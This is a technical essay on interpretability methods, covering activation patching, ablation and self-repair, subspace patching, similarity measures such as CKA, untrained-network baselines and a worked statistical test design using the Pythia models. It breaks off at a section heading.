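Activation patching replaces activations with those from a particular second prompt, and researchers do it in two directions. Noising inserts an activation from a run that gives the wrong answer into one that gives the right answer, and denoising does the reverse. If either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer, as in an OR gate, noising one part changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If both parts are needed, as in an AND gate, noising one part is enough to lose the right answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

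Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising and denoising measurements differ by exactly the interaction between the component and its bypass. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the John-and-Mary task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A list of the most influential components can therefore depend heavily on how a researcher constructs the second prompt.

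Two companion papers from August 2026 also compare denoising with ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that in some networks, patching any one of several components flips the output while ablating any one does not, because the components are redundant, as in the OR gate. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* tested a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and found a clear gap between the patching effect and the ablation effect in all five cases. It also measured non-negligible interactions between ablations in different layers. Five cases show that such interactions occur in a real model, but are too few to show how common they are.

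### The Hydra effect

Redundancy is easiest to see when a later component changes its output in response to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport someone plays. They measured how much each layer's output contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Then they ablated the layer by substituting activations from 15 other prompts and measured how much the logit fell.

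In most layers and prompts, the total damage was smaller than the direct contribution. It should normally be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the preferred token, also helped the recovery by pushing it down less when the attention layer that supported the token was missing. Around the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

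McGrath and colleagues describe the model's layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because the later attention layers hardly changed, apart from the one that compensated. But they tracked only each layer's contribution to one token's logit, whereas Csordás and colleagues compared whole output vectors. A layer's output could change in many directions without affecting that one logit. The Hydra effect is itself a causal influence of one layer on another, but a researcher who records only the model's output would miss it, because the output stays nearly the same.

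Ablating the primary and backup components together exposes the redundancy. In the John-and-Mary circuit, several backup heads copy the correct name when the usual mover heads are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the margin by which the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's, which was 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating eleven primary and backup heads individually gave reductions in this margin that summed to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together reduced it by 1.30, so interactions between the heads added 0.63. The effects of ablating a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive, so it is unlikely that any eleven heads would interact this strongly.

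### What causes self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda call this kind of compensation self-repair and measure it for individual heads:

```
self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when they remove that contribution, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary training text, so it isn't specific to factual questions. The amount varied greatly between tokens. On some, the logit barely recovered, and on others the model did better without the head.

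Some of the repair requires no learned backup. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the number as a rough indication. A researcher could mistake this architectural effect for coupling between two learned components.

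Another part comes from a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed. For one head in Llama 7B, on the tokens where it mattered most, the neuron that compensated most out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's effect over 40% of the time. Different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

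Rushing and Nanda also suggest that some heads perform a task only if an earlier head has not already done it. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the mover heads normally receive, the backup heads began copying names, which supports this explanation. But heads that continue repeated patterns did not seem to have backups, so the explanation probably covers only some tasks.

### The strength of an ablation

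Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like an emergency response is usually a connection that was active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to different values and measured each value as a dose λ:

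```
λ = (new value − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)
```

The midpoint is the average of the neuron's values on the true and the false statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps their values. Suppose a neuron is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond the false value, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. The same ablation method can therefore have opposite effects on two prompts, which would make self-repair look erratic.

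Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later component changed roughly in a straight line:

```
contribution = constant + γλ
```

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they counteract the signal in the intact model and do so less as the signal weakens. The other 16 pass the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump rather than follow a line.

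Later directions tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned better with what the main neurons write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that some of the routes visible in the weights carry a signal during normal operation.

The evidence doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. The straight lines describe averages over hundreds of prompts, and an average can be straight even if a component switches on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task at one token position, and chose the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth. In the John-and-Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two numbers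 may not conflict, because removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, and swapping a neuron's value need not. Coupling is better measured by trying several doses and reporting a slope, particularly when comparing two checkpoints whose activations differ in size.

### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers can also patch a subspace within a layer by replacing the activation's projection onto it with the projection from another prompt, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce a large effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

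The illusion can occur in just two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, and the output equals the second coordinate, which is 0 on both prompts. Prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Their projections onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 differ by √2, so patching from A into B along this direction adds (1, 1) to B's activation. The activation becomes (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. Yet patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, leaves the output at 0. The diagonal patch changes the output because it turns a difference in the disconnected first coordinate into a change in the dormant second one.

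Makelov and colleagues report that the illusion also occurs in higher-dimensional subspaces. It is a particular risk for methods such as distributed alignment search, which optimise a subspace for its effect on the output. One warning sign is that the subspace has a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it. A researcher can also check for the illusion by removing the part of the subspace that the next weight matrix sends to zero and repeating the patch. In the example, this leaves only the second coordinate, and the effect disappears.

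Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest the claim that subspace patching acts through dormant pathways. One reason for caution is that a direction can have a disconnected part without being illusory. Suppose the activation is (t, t), and the output again equals the second coordinate. The diagonal direction is still half disconnected, but patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole activation, because the second coordinate also varies. Whether a direction is illusory depends on whether the patch moves the part that affects the output to a value it takes in normal use.

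### Side effects between separate subspaces

Changing a genuine subspace for one concept may still affect other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to find features for these concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features corresponded to only one concept, and probes could detect each concept separately. They then raised one feature at a time to five times its normal maximum and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts changed.

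The intended concept changed, but so did many of the others. These side effects can be summarised by dividing the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. For a standard autoencoder trained on nearly uncorrelated concepts, this ratio averaged 0.30 in Pythia and 0.25 in Gemma. A ratio of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, although each may be smaller than it.

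When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the effects added almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.93 or higher, so the interaction term in the earlier formula was close to zero. They interpret this as evidence that the features act on disjoint subspaces, and conclude that disjoint subspaces don't guarantee selective effects. That conclusion is sound, because a later component can add two orthogonal directions and write the sum to a third. Changing either direction then changes the third, and the two effects add. But additive effects don't prove that the subspaces are disjoint. Two features that point in the same direction would also have additive effects if the rest of the network responded linearly.

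In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) looked for similar side effects between safety-related behaviours in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they wrote matched prompts for five kinds of refusal, including refusals to reproduce copyrighted text and to help with deception. For each kind, they subtracted the activations for prompts that elicit compliance from those for prompts that elicit refusal, and used two principal components of the differences as the subspace for that kind. They then removed one subspace from the activations and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed on prompts of the other kinds.

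Removing the subspace for one kind of refusal often affected other kinds as much as the intended one. These effects could be asymmetric, with the removal of the subspace for one kind, A, strongly affecting another, B, while removing the subspace for B hardly affected A. Overlap between subspaces is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. Pairs with more overlap tended to affect each other more, but some high-overlap pairs had weak effects and some low-overlap pairs had strong ones. The broadest effects tended to come from removing subspaces close to the directions that track the model's final decision to refuse or comply.

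The strong effects between low-overlap pairs are not good evidence that separate subspaces influence each other, because Sharma and colleagues removed the shared decision directions before measuring overlap but kept them in the subspaces they ablated. Two subspaces could therefore have little measured overlap but both contain the directions that decide whether the model refuses, so ablating either one would affect both behaviours. Ablating the subspaces used to measure overlap, which exclude these directions, would show how much influence remains.

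## Separating what training did from what the architecture does

Distant layers of an untrained network can have correlated activations and similar representations, and can influence each other. Before attributing any coupling to training, a researcher has to work out how much the connections, the normalisation and the shared input would produce without training.

### Coupling that needs no learning

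The residual stream couples layers simply by carrying old content forward. Suppose each layer adds an independent random vector of the same size, so that every layer contributes one unit of variance. The stream then has 12 units after layer 12 and 24 after layer 24, and 12 of these are the same. The correlation between the two layers along any direction is

```
12 / √(12 × 24) = √(12/24) = 0.71
```

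although no layer in this example reads anything. If the vectors vary equally in all directions, every canonical correlation between the two layers is 0.71 and linear CKA is 0.5. The size of the starting embedding also matters. If it contributes another 100 units of variance, the correlation rises to √(112/124) = 0.95, so a network whose layers add little at initialisation will look tightly coupled.

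Correlations in trained networks can fall well below these values. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) measured correlations between the layers of two 12-layer vision transformers that had learned from images without labels. Neighbouring layers had an average correlation of 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.84 in the larger one. In the smaller model, the correlation between the last layer and each of the first four was below 0.10. If the embedding and every layer made equal, independent contributions, neighbours would average about 0.90 and the distant pairs would range from 0.39 to 0.62. Independent additions could bring a correlation below 0.10 only if the stream had over 100 times as much variance at the last layer as at the early one. The correlations could also be this low because later layers cancel what earlier ones wrote. Determining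 how much of the reduction came from training would require an untrained control.

Normalisation couples directions that are otherwise unrelated. The vector (2, 4) has a squared length of 20, and the first coordinate contributes 20% of it. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives (0.45, 0.89). If an experimenter sets the first coordinate to zero before rescaling, the result is (0, 1), so the second coordinate is larger by a factor of 1/√0.8 = 1.12. In a larger space, every remaining direction grows by the same factor. Ablating the first coordinate therefore changes the output of a component that reads only the second, even if the component's weights are random. Normalisation also makes the directions statistically dependent, as in the earlier example of points on a sphere.

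All layers also process the same text, starting from the same embeddings, and random weights preserve much of the embeddings' structure. If two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, multiplying both by a random 768 × 768 matrix gives two vectors whose cosine similarity is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This is why CKA was so high in the earlier example of two random maps with the same ten-dimensional inputs. Shared input may also explain why CKA between the starting embedding and the final output was 0.58 in the smaller vision transformer, even though early layers had little correlation with the final output.

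*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that in randomly initialised transformers, the last-token vectors of different sequences become more similar with depth. If half of each vector's squared length lies along one common direction, two otherwise unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. CCA and CKA avoid this problem by subtracting the mean activation first, but raw cosine similarity doesn't.

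### How similar are untrained networks?

Researchers have compared trained and untrained networks since the early work on CKA. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image datasets had similar early layers, and that untrained networks resembled them much less. They also found a grid pattern in the CKA scores of a trained ResNet, which they attributed to the architecture. Activations just after a skip connection rejoined the main path resembled each other, while activations from inside the blocks did not, as carry-over through the skip connections would produce.

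Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for 4,000 passes through the data and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times, including before training. In a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, the first layer reached a CKA of nearly 1 with its random starting state. That is a much closer match than the corresponding 2019 value, which they put at slightly above 0.8 for a ten-layer network. Once the ResNet fitted its training images perfectly, its first layer was more similar to random initialisations, including unrelated ones, than to its own state when the network performed best on new images.

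Training may have changed a layer even if its CKA is near 1. Sharon and Dar also trained linear classifiers on the layer's activations at different times and compared how the classifiers divided the space of images. The classifiers' agreement varied more than CKA did, which suggests that CKA did not capture some changes relevant to the task.

Comparisons between different networks disagree about whether training raises similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computed CKA between pairs of 14 language models on 800 problems. The average was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained ones. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models align 30 to 100 times as strongly as their randomly initialised counterparts. The two papers used different models, data and measures, and a ratio can be large simply because the untrained score is close to zero. Although neither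 result concerns layers within one network, both suggest that researchers need to measure the untrained baseline separately for each architecture and similarity measure.

### Deconfounded CKA

Another option is to remove the effect of shared input from the score itself. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this for CKA. To the two similarity matrices that CKA compares, K_A = XXᵀ and K_B = YYᵀ, they add a third, K₀, which contains the similarities between the raw inputs:

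1. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K_A. This multiple is α = sum(K₀ × K_A) / sum(K₀ × K₀), where × multiplies matching entries.
2. Subtract αK₀ from K_A, then do the same for K_B with its own multiple.
3. Set any negative eigenvalues of the remainders to zero and rescale, because CKA requires matrices without negative eigenvalues.
4. Compute CKA between the results.

For example, suppose four pairs of inputs have raw similarities (1, 1, 0, 0), and their similarities are (3, 3, 1, 0) in A and (3, 3, 0, 1) in B. Apart from centring, CKA is the cosine between the lists for A and B, which is 18/19 = 0.95. The multiple of the raw similarities that best fits each list is 3, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The cosine is now 0, because A and B had only the structure of the input in common.

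Cui and colleagues first demonstrated the method on the first layer of ResNet-18, using 20 images. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. CKA between the random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on a different dataset. After deconfounding, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

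In a larger test, they compared one network trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling the entries of its weight matrices.

| Trained pairs detected | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Deconfounded, noise | Deconfounded, shuffled weights |
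|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–4% |

Deconfounding helped in blocks 3 and 4, but almost no pairs passed in the deeper half of the network. The deep layers of networks trained on different tasks may really be different, or similarity between raw pixels may be a poor description of what deep layers inherit from the input.

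A researcher could apply the same correction to two layers of one transformer, with the similarities between token embeddings as K₀. This would remove only the dependence proportional to K₀, and would miss, for example, dependence that arises because both layers use the surrounding text. If training tends to produce weights that preserve the input's structure, the correction could also remove that effect of training along with the structure that random weights would have preserved.

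### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features in a model. If a feature responds to a recognisable concept, they may assume that the model learned it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal model and on four variants:

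- the model at step 0, before any training
- a re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix
- a re-randomised model that kept the trained embeddings
- the trained model with random noise in place of embeddings, drawn afresh each time a token appeared

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations for 100 features and then used each explanation to identify the tokens that activated the feature. The score measured how well it did this. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the variants with random weights scored about as well as the trained model. Only the variant with noise for embeddings scored near chance. Consistent embeddings therefore seem to matter more than trained weights for a high score.

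Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained model from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of tokens at deeper layers, while in the random models they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature at layer 12 of the largest step-0 model responded to the word "trainers", while one at layer 8 of the trained model responded to words such as "development" and "authority" in texts about economic development. Random weights can produce a feature like the one for "trainers" just by passing along the token's identity.

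*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran a wider set of tests on one layer of Pythia-1B. Automated interpretability scores were again only slightly higher for the trained model, but it did clearly better on most tests based on labelled concepts. Still, classifiers trained directly on the residual stream to detect properties such as a text's language or topic reached 84% accuracy on the untrained model, compared with 94% on the trained one. If guessing would give 50%, then 34 of the trained model's 44 points above chance were available without training the model. The classifiers learn from labels, so they need only a residual stream that still reflects which words are in the text.

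The untrained model even scored better on one test, which measures whether disabling the features for one class worsens only that class's classifier. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing these scores, because the test measures changes in accuracy and the untrained model's classifiers were already less accurate. The same caution applies to any coupling measure that depends on how well the network performs.

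*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer gap using a method that looks for features in a model's raw dimensions. Random versions of three models scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings, which survive random projections. It used only one random seed, and several would show how much the untrained score varies.

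### Six controls

The following controls are roughly in order of strictness.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture and text | Whether larger or more uneven weights would raise the score by themselves |
| Training checkpoints | Architecture, text and this network's own starting weights | Which aspect of training caused a change |
| Re-randomised weights | Also the norm or singular values of each trained matrix | Coupling that training created by changing those norms or singular values |
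| Random subspaces of equal size and variance | The whole trained network | Whether coupling was already widespread before training |
| Training on shuffled data | Architecture and training recipe | Coupling learned from whatever survives the shuffling |
| Layer updates in place of layer states | The trained network and text, minus the carried-over sum | Dependence through the shared input |

The minimum baseline is the untrained network, and the studies of block coupling and synergy both used it or an early checkpoint. A series of checkpoints also shows when a change happened, but only if the measure can detect it. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer transformer. Existing similarity measures separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest but did not distinguish the later ones from each other. Tensor similarity, a new measure based on the weights,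 showed several distinct stages. In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026), mean SVCCA fell early in training and then levelled off. Evenly spaced checkpoints could therefore miss most of the change, and a curve that is flat late in training may only show that the measure cannot detect changes still happening in the network.

Simultaneous change in two layers is also weak evidence that training aligned one with the other. Sharon and Dar found that the layers of a vision transformer changed in step during training, which they attribute to skip connections. If an early layer begins to write something new to the residual stream, every later state of the stream will contain it, so all the later layers will appear to change at the same moment.

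The simplest way to re-randomise the weights is to replace each trained matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did. This preserves the norm but not the spectrum (the set of singular values). In a 768 × 768 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, the strongest direction accounts for only about 0.5% of the squared norm. If the trained matrix's strongest direction accounted for 10%, the control would lack a strong channel that could couple layers whichever way it pointed. A stricter method is to compute the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ, keep the singular values S, and replace U and V with random rotations. The rotation control in Fernando and Guitchounts's study of Jacobians also preserved the angles between each layer's input and output directions.

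The random-subspace control tests whether two chosen parts are more coupled than arbitrary parts of the same trained network. The random subspaces should match the chosen ones in variance as well as dimension, because a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream contains about 8% of the variance on average, while the top 64 principal components may contain most of it. To match both, the researcher can group principal components with similar variances and randomly rotate the directions within each group. If the chosen and random subspaces score equally, the coupling may still be a product of training, but it isn't specific to the chosen parts.

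Training a second network on text whose tokens have been shuffled within each document helps separate the effects of the optimizer from those of the language. The second network has the same optimizer, weight decay and word frequencies, but no word order to learn from. Any coupling that appears in both networks doesn't depend on word order, though it could still come from topics or common words. It still counts as training-induced under the definition used here, because the untrained network lacks it. This control requires a second full training run.

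Finally, researchers can compare layer updates instead of the full stream. In the example with independent vectors, this lowers the correlation between layers 12 and 24 from 0.71 to 0. Updates still depend on the shared tokens, so researchers should combine this comparison with an untrained baseline. Comparing updates can also miss an effect of training. For example, if all the layers between 12 and 24 have learned to leave a signal unchanged, the preserved signal will appear in the full stream but not in the updates.

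### Is random initialisation too weak a null?

Training changes the sizes and spectra of the weights as well as their directions, so a trained network may score higher than an untrained one on some measure for reasons that have little to do with which layers read from which. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this. On several SAE measures, their re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, which they suspect is due to the difference in weight norms. A researcher who used only the step-0 model as a baseline would have credited the whole gap to learned features.

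However, the norms and spectra are also products of training, so a control that copies them from the trained network tests only whether the learned directions affect coupling beyond the effect of the learned sizes. Suppose a coupling score is 0.60 in the trained network, 0.30 in the untrained one, 0.40 with matched norms and 0.50 with matched spectra. Training as a whole then raised the score by 0.30, and the learned directions added 0.10 beyond what the spectra produce. Reporting all the controls gives a range for training's contribution. If the trained network scores higher than every control, the conclusion that training increased coupling doesn't depend on which control is right.

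Different nulls also rule out different explanations. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 162 trained vision models. It used random noise to control for chance, the first 50 principal components of the images' pixels to control for image statistics, and untrained versions of all 79 architectures to control for architecture. The paper concludes that architecture and image statistics may contribute to shared dimensions that predict human judgments of similarity. In untrained networks, though, it found no comparable link between how widely a dimension recurs and how well it predicts activity in the visual cortex of macaques. The importance of the architecture can therefore depend on which outcome researchers measure.

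Different nulls can give opposite results. In the third block of Cui and colleagues' networks, ordinary CKA detected every trained pair when the random networks had shuffled weights and none when they had added noise. Such a result leaves the question open for that measure, and averaging the two nulls or picking the more favourable one would be a mistake.

### Why not subtract the untrained score?

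The difference between the trained and untrained scores doesn't measure how much coupling training added, because architecture and training don't make separate contributions that sum in scores such as correlation and CKA.

Correlations can't exceed 1, so the same added signal raises a high correlation less than a low one. Suppose two layers share carried-over content with a variance of 4, and each has private content with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 4/5 = 0.80. If training adds a new shared signal with a variance of 1 to both layers, the correlation becomes 5/6 = 0.83, a gain of 0.03. Without the carried-over content, the same signal would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.50. Distant layers usually share less carried-over content than neighbours, so subtracting the correlation before training from the correlation after it could make training seem to couple distant layers more strongly,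 even if it added the same signal everywhere.

A possible remedy is to divide the gain by the maximum possible gain over the baseline, adapting the rescaling that Gröger and colleagues use for the permutation null. The results still differ, at 0.17 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Converting the correlations to Gaussian mutual information gives gains of 0.08 and 0.14 nats, which are closer but not equal. The covariance rises by exactly 1 in both cases, but it depends on the scale of the activations, which training also changes.

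*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that when similarity is measured by the highest score across pairs of layers, subtracting a permutation baseline can reverse a trend with model size. For example, if a small model has a highest score of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.10, and a large model has 0.62 and 0.15, the differences are 0.50 and 0.47, so the large model scores higher only before the subtraction. Subtracting an untrained network's score could have the same effect if that score varies with size.

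Training can also change how much correlation the architecture produces. In the stream of equal, independent writes, the untrained correlation between layers 12 and 24 is 0.71. Suppose training doubles the size of each write from layers 13 to 24, so that each contributes 4 units of variance instead of 1. Carry-over alone would then give √(12/60) = 0.45. If the measured correlation after training is 0.60, subtracting the untrained score gives −0.11, which suggests that training weakened the coupling. Subtracting the score of a control with matched sizes gives +0.15. Both numbers are correct, because training diluted the old content and also made the new content depend on it. Something similar may have happened in *Convergence Without Understanding*, where untrained language models scored 0.25 higher than trained ones. The paper takes the untrained models' high score as evidence that much of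 the trained models' similarity is architectural, but training may have replaced that similarity with a different kind.

In some cases, it makes no sense to attribute one share of the coupling to training and another to the architecture. Suppose layer 20 learns to read a direction that layer 3 writes to, and the signal can reach it only through the skip connections. The coupling then requires both training to align the two layers and skip connections to carry the signal. The untrained control can still show whether training changed the coupling in this architecture, especially if the researcher reports the trained and untrained scores, their variation across random seeds, and the difference between them.

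## A complete test, from the claim to the verdict

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that training couples a 20-dimensional subspace early in a 24-layer language model to a 20-dimensional subspace late in the same model. The researcher needs a model whose developers released the untrained weights, checkpoints from throughout training, and several runs with different random seeds.

### The Pythia suite

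Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of models for studies of this kind, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each run has 154 checkpoints: step 0, before training; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512; and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

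Two of the sizes have 24 layers. The 410-million-parameter model has a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has one of 2,048. The smaller model suits this study better because it has more seeds. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and saved checkpoints at the same 154 steps. The seed determines the initial weights and how the documents are divided into batches.

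### Fixing the claim and the subspaces

The researcher has to choose A and B before looking at any coupling scores. Here, A is a subspace of what layer 5 adds to the residual stream, and B is a subspace of what layer 20 adds. Comparing only what each layer adds keeps content that the residual stream carries from layer to layer from inflating the result.

A contains the directions that encode a word's part of speech, and B contains those that encode its semantic tag, a label for its meaning or role. Van der Wal and colleagues used both kinds of label, with 51 part-of-speech categories and 69 semantic categories. To find A, the researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from layer 5's output and takes the top 20 singular vectors of the classifier's weights. To find B, the researcher does the same with semantic tags at layer 20.

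The claim now has two parts. Both the statistical dependence between A and B and the causal influence of A on B should be stronger in the trained network than in the same network before training.

The researcher uses one set of labelled texts to find the subspaces and a second, unlabelled set for all the coupling measurements. The subspaces are found from scratch at every checkpoint, including step 0. Because the search uses the labels rather than coupling, it doesn't directly favour coupled directions. Both sets should come from outside the Pile. Each run covers about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, but runs with different seeds presumably leave out different text, so hardly any of the Pile would be new to all ten runs.

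### Measures and controls

The statistical measure is the top canonical correlation between A and B, which can detect even a single shared direction. Part of speech and meaning both depend heavily on the word itself, so the researcher first regresses the current token's embedding out of both A and B.

The causal measure is resample ablation at one token. The researcher replaces A's part of layer 5's output with its value from another document and records the change in B. The influence score is the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square difference in B between two random documents. A score of 0 means B didn't change, and 1 means it changed as much as if the whole text had been different. The researcher also repeats the test, moving A only a quarter of the way to the other document's value. If B responds linearly, the score should be a quarter as large.

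Both measurements should use the same networks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tracked synergy through the training of Pythia-1B but disabled heads in other models, so they didn't show whether the structure that emerged in Pythia had a causal role there.

Four comparisons help to interpret the scores:

- shuffled documents, for the correlation that chance produces
- the untrained network from the same seed
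- re-randomised weights, with the trained network's singular values and random singular vectors
- random subspaces of the trained network, with the same dimensions and variance as A and B

The re-randomised network keeps the trained embeddings, so it starts from the same representation of the input as the trained network does. One of the variants that Heap and colleagues tested also kept them.

### How many samples?

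The researcher takes one token from each of 20,000 unrelated documents, always at the same position, such as the 200th. The samples are then close to independent, and position can't create a correlation because it never varies.

With 20 dimensions on each side, Wachter's law puts the upper edge of the chance correlations at

```
2 √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.063
```

With 1,000 documents, the edge would be 0.28. Bykhovskaya and Gorin also cover the case of few dimensions and many samples. If the parts are independent, the number of samples times the squared top correlation behaves like the largest eigenvalue of ZZᵀ, where Z here is a 20 × 20 matrix of independent standard normal numbers. The top correlation therefore averages about 0.059 by chance and exceeds about 0.065 in 5% of cases.

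This sample is large enough to detect weak coupling. A true correlation of 0.1 would appear as about 0.11, but correlations below about 0.03 would be indistinguishable from chance. These figures wouldn't hold for 20,000 tokens from a few long documents, because tokens from the same document aren't independent.

### How many shuffles?

If the researcher names layers 5 and 20 in advance, there is only one comparison. The lowest p-value that K shuffles can give is 1/(K + 1), so 19 shuffles are just enough to reach the 5% level. Several hundred would give a more stable threshold.

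Searching all the layers means testing 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of 0.00018 or lower:

```
1/(K + 1) ≤ 0.05/276        K ≥ 5,519
```

With 200 shuffles, no pair could pass, however strong its coupling. Gröger and colleagues instead apply each shuffle to all the layers and record the highest of the 276 scores. This gives a single p-value for the whole search, which can be as low as 0.001 with 999 shuffles. It also avoids the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers have similar scores.

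In this example, searching for the best pair of layers would raise the threshold from 0.065 to at most about 0.073. The search has a larger effect on the comparison with the untrained network. A researcher who picks the best pair in the trained network also has to pick the best pair in the untrained one and compare the two maxima.

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages leave out the added 1, which makes most published permutation p-values too low by about 1/K, and some exactly zero. A p-value of zero would pass the Bonferroni threshold however few shuffles were run. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added 1 is exact if, among other conditions, the shuffles all effectively differ from each other and from the original order. With 20,000 documents, a repeat is practically impossible.

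*Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) describes two further errors in brain-imaging research. One affects the canonical correlations after the first. Suppose A and B share exactly one direction. The second correlation in the real data is the highest that chance produces in the remaining 19 dimensions of each part. But shuffling also destroys the real link, so the second correlation in the shuffled data is the second highest that chance produces in 20 dimensions. That is usually lower, so the test finds too many shared directions. Winkler and colleagues correct this by removing the earlier canonical variables before testing each later correlation.

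The other error comes from regressing out the embedding's 1,024 coordinates. This leaves the residuals for 20,000 documents with only about 19,000 degrees of freedom. The residuals are no longer exchangeable, and shuffling them gives chance correlations that are slightly too low. By the same approximation as above, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 11% of the time. Winkler and colleagues correct this by expressing the residuals in a smaller set of coordinates, one for each remaining degree of freedom, and shuffling those.

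### Following subspaces as they rotate

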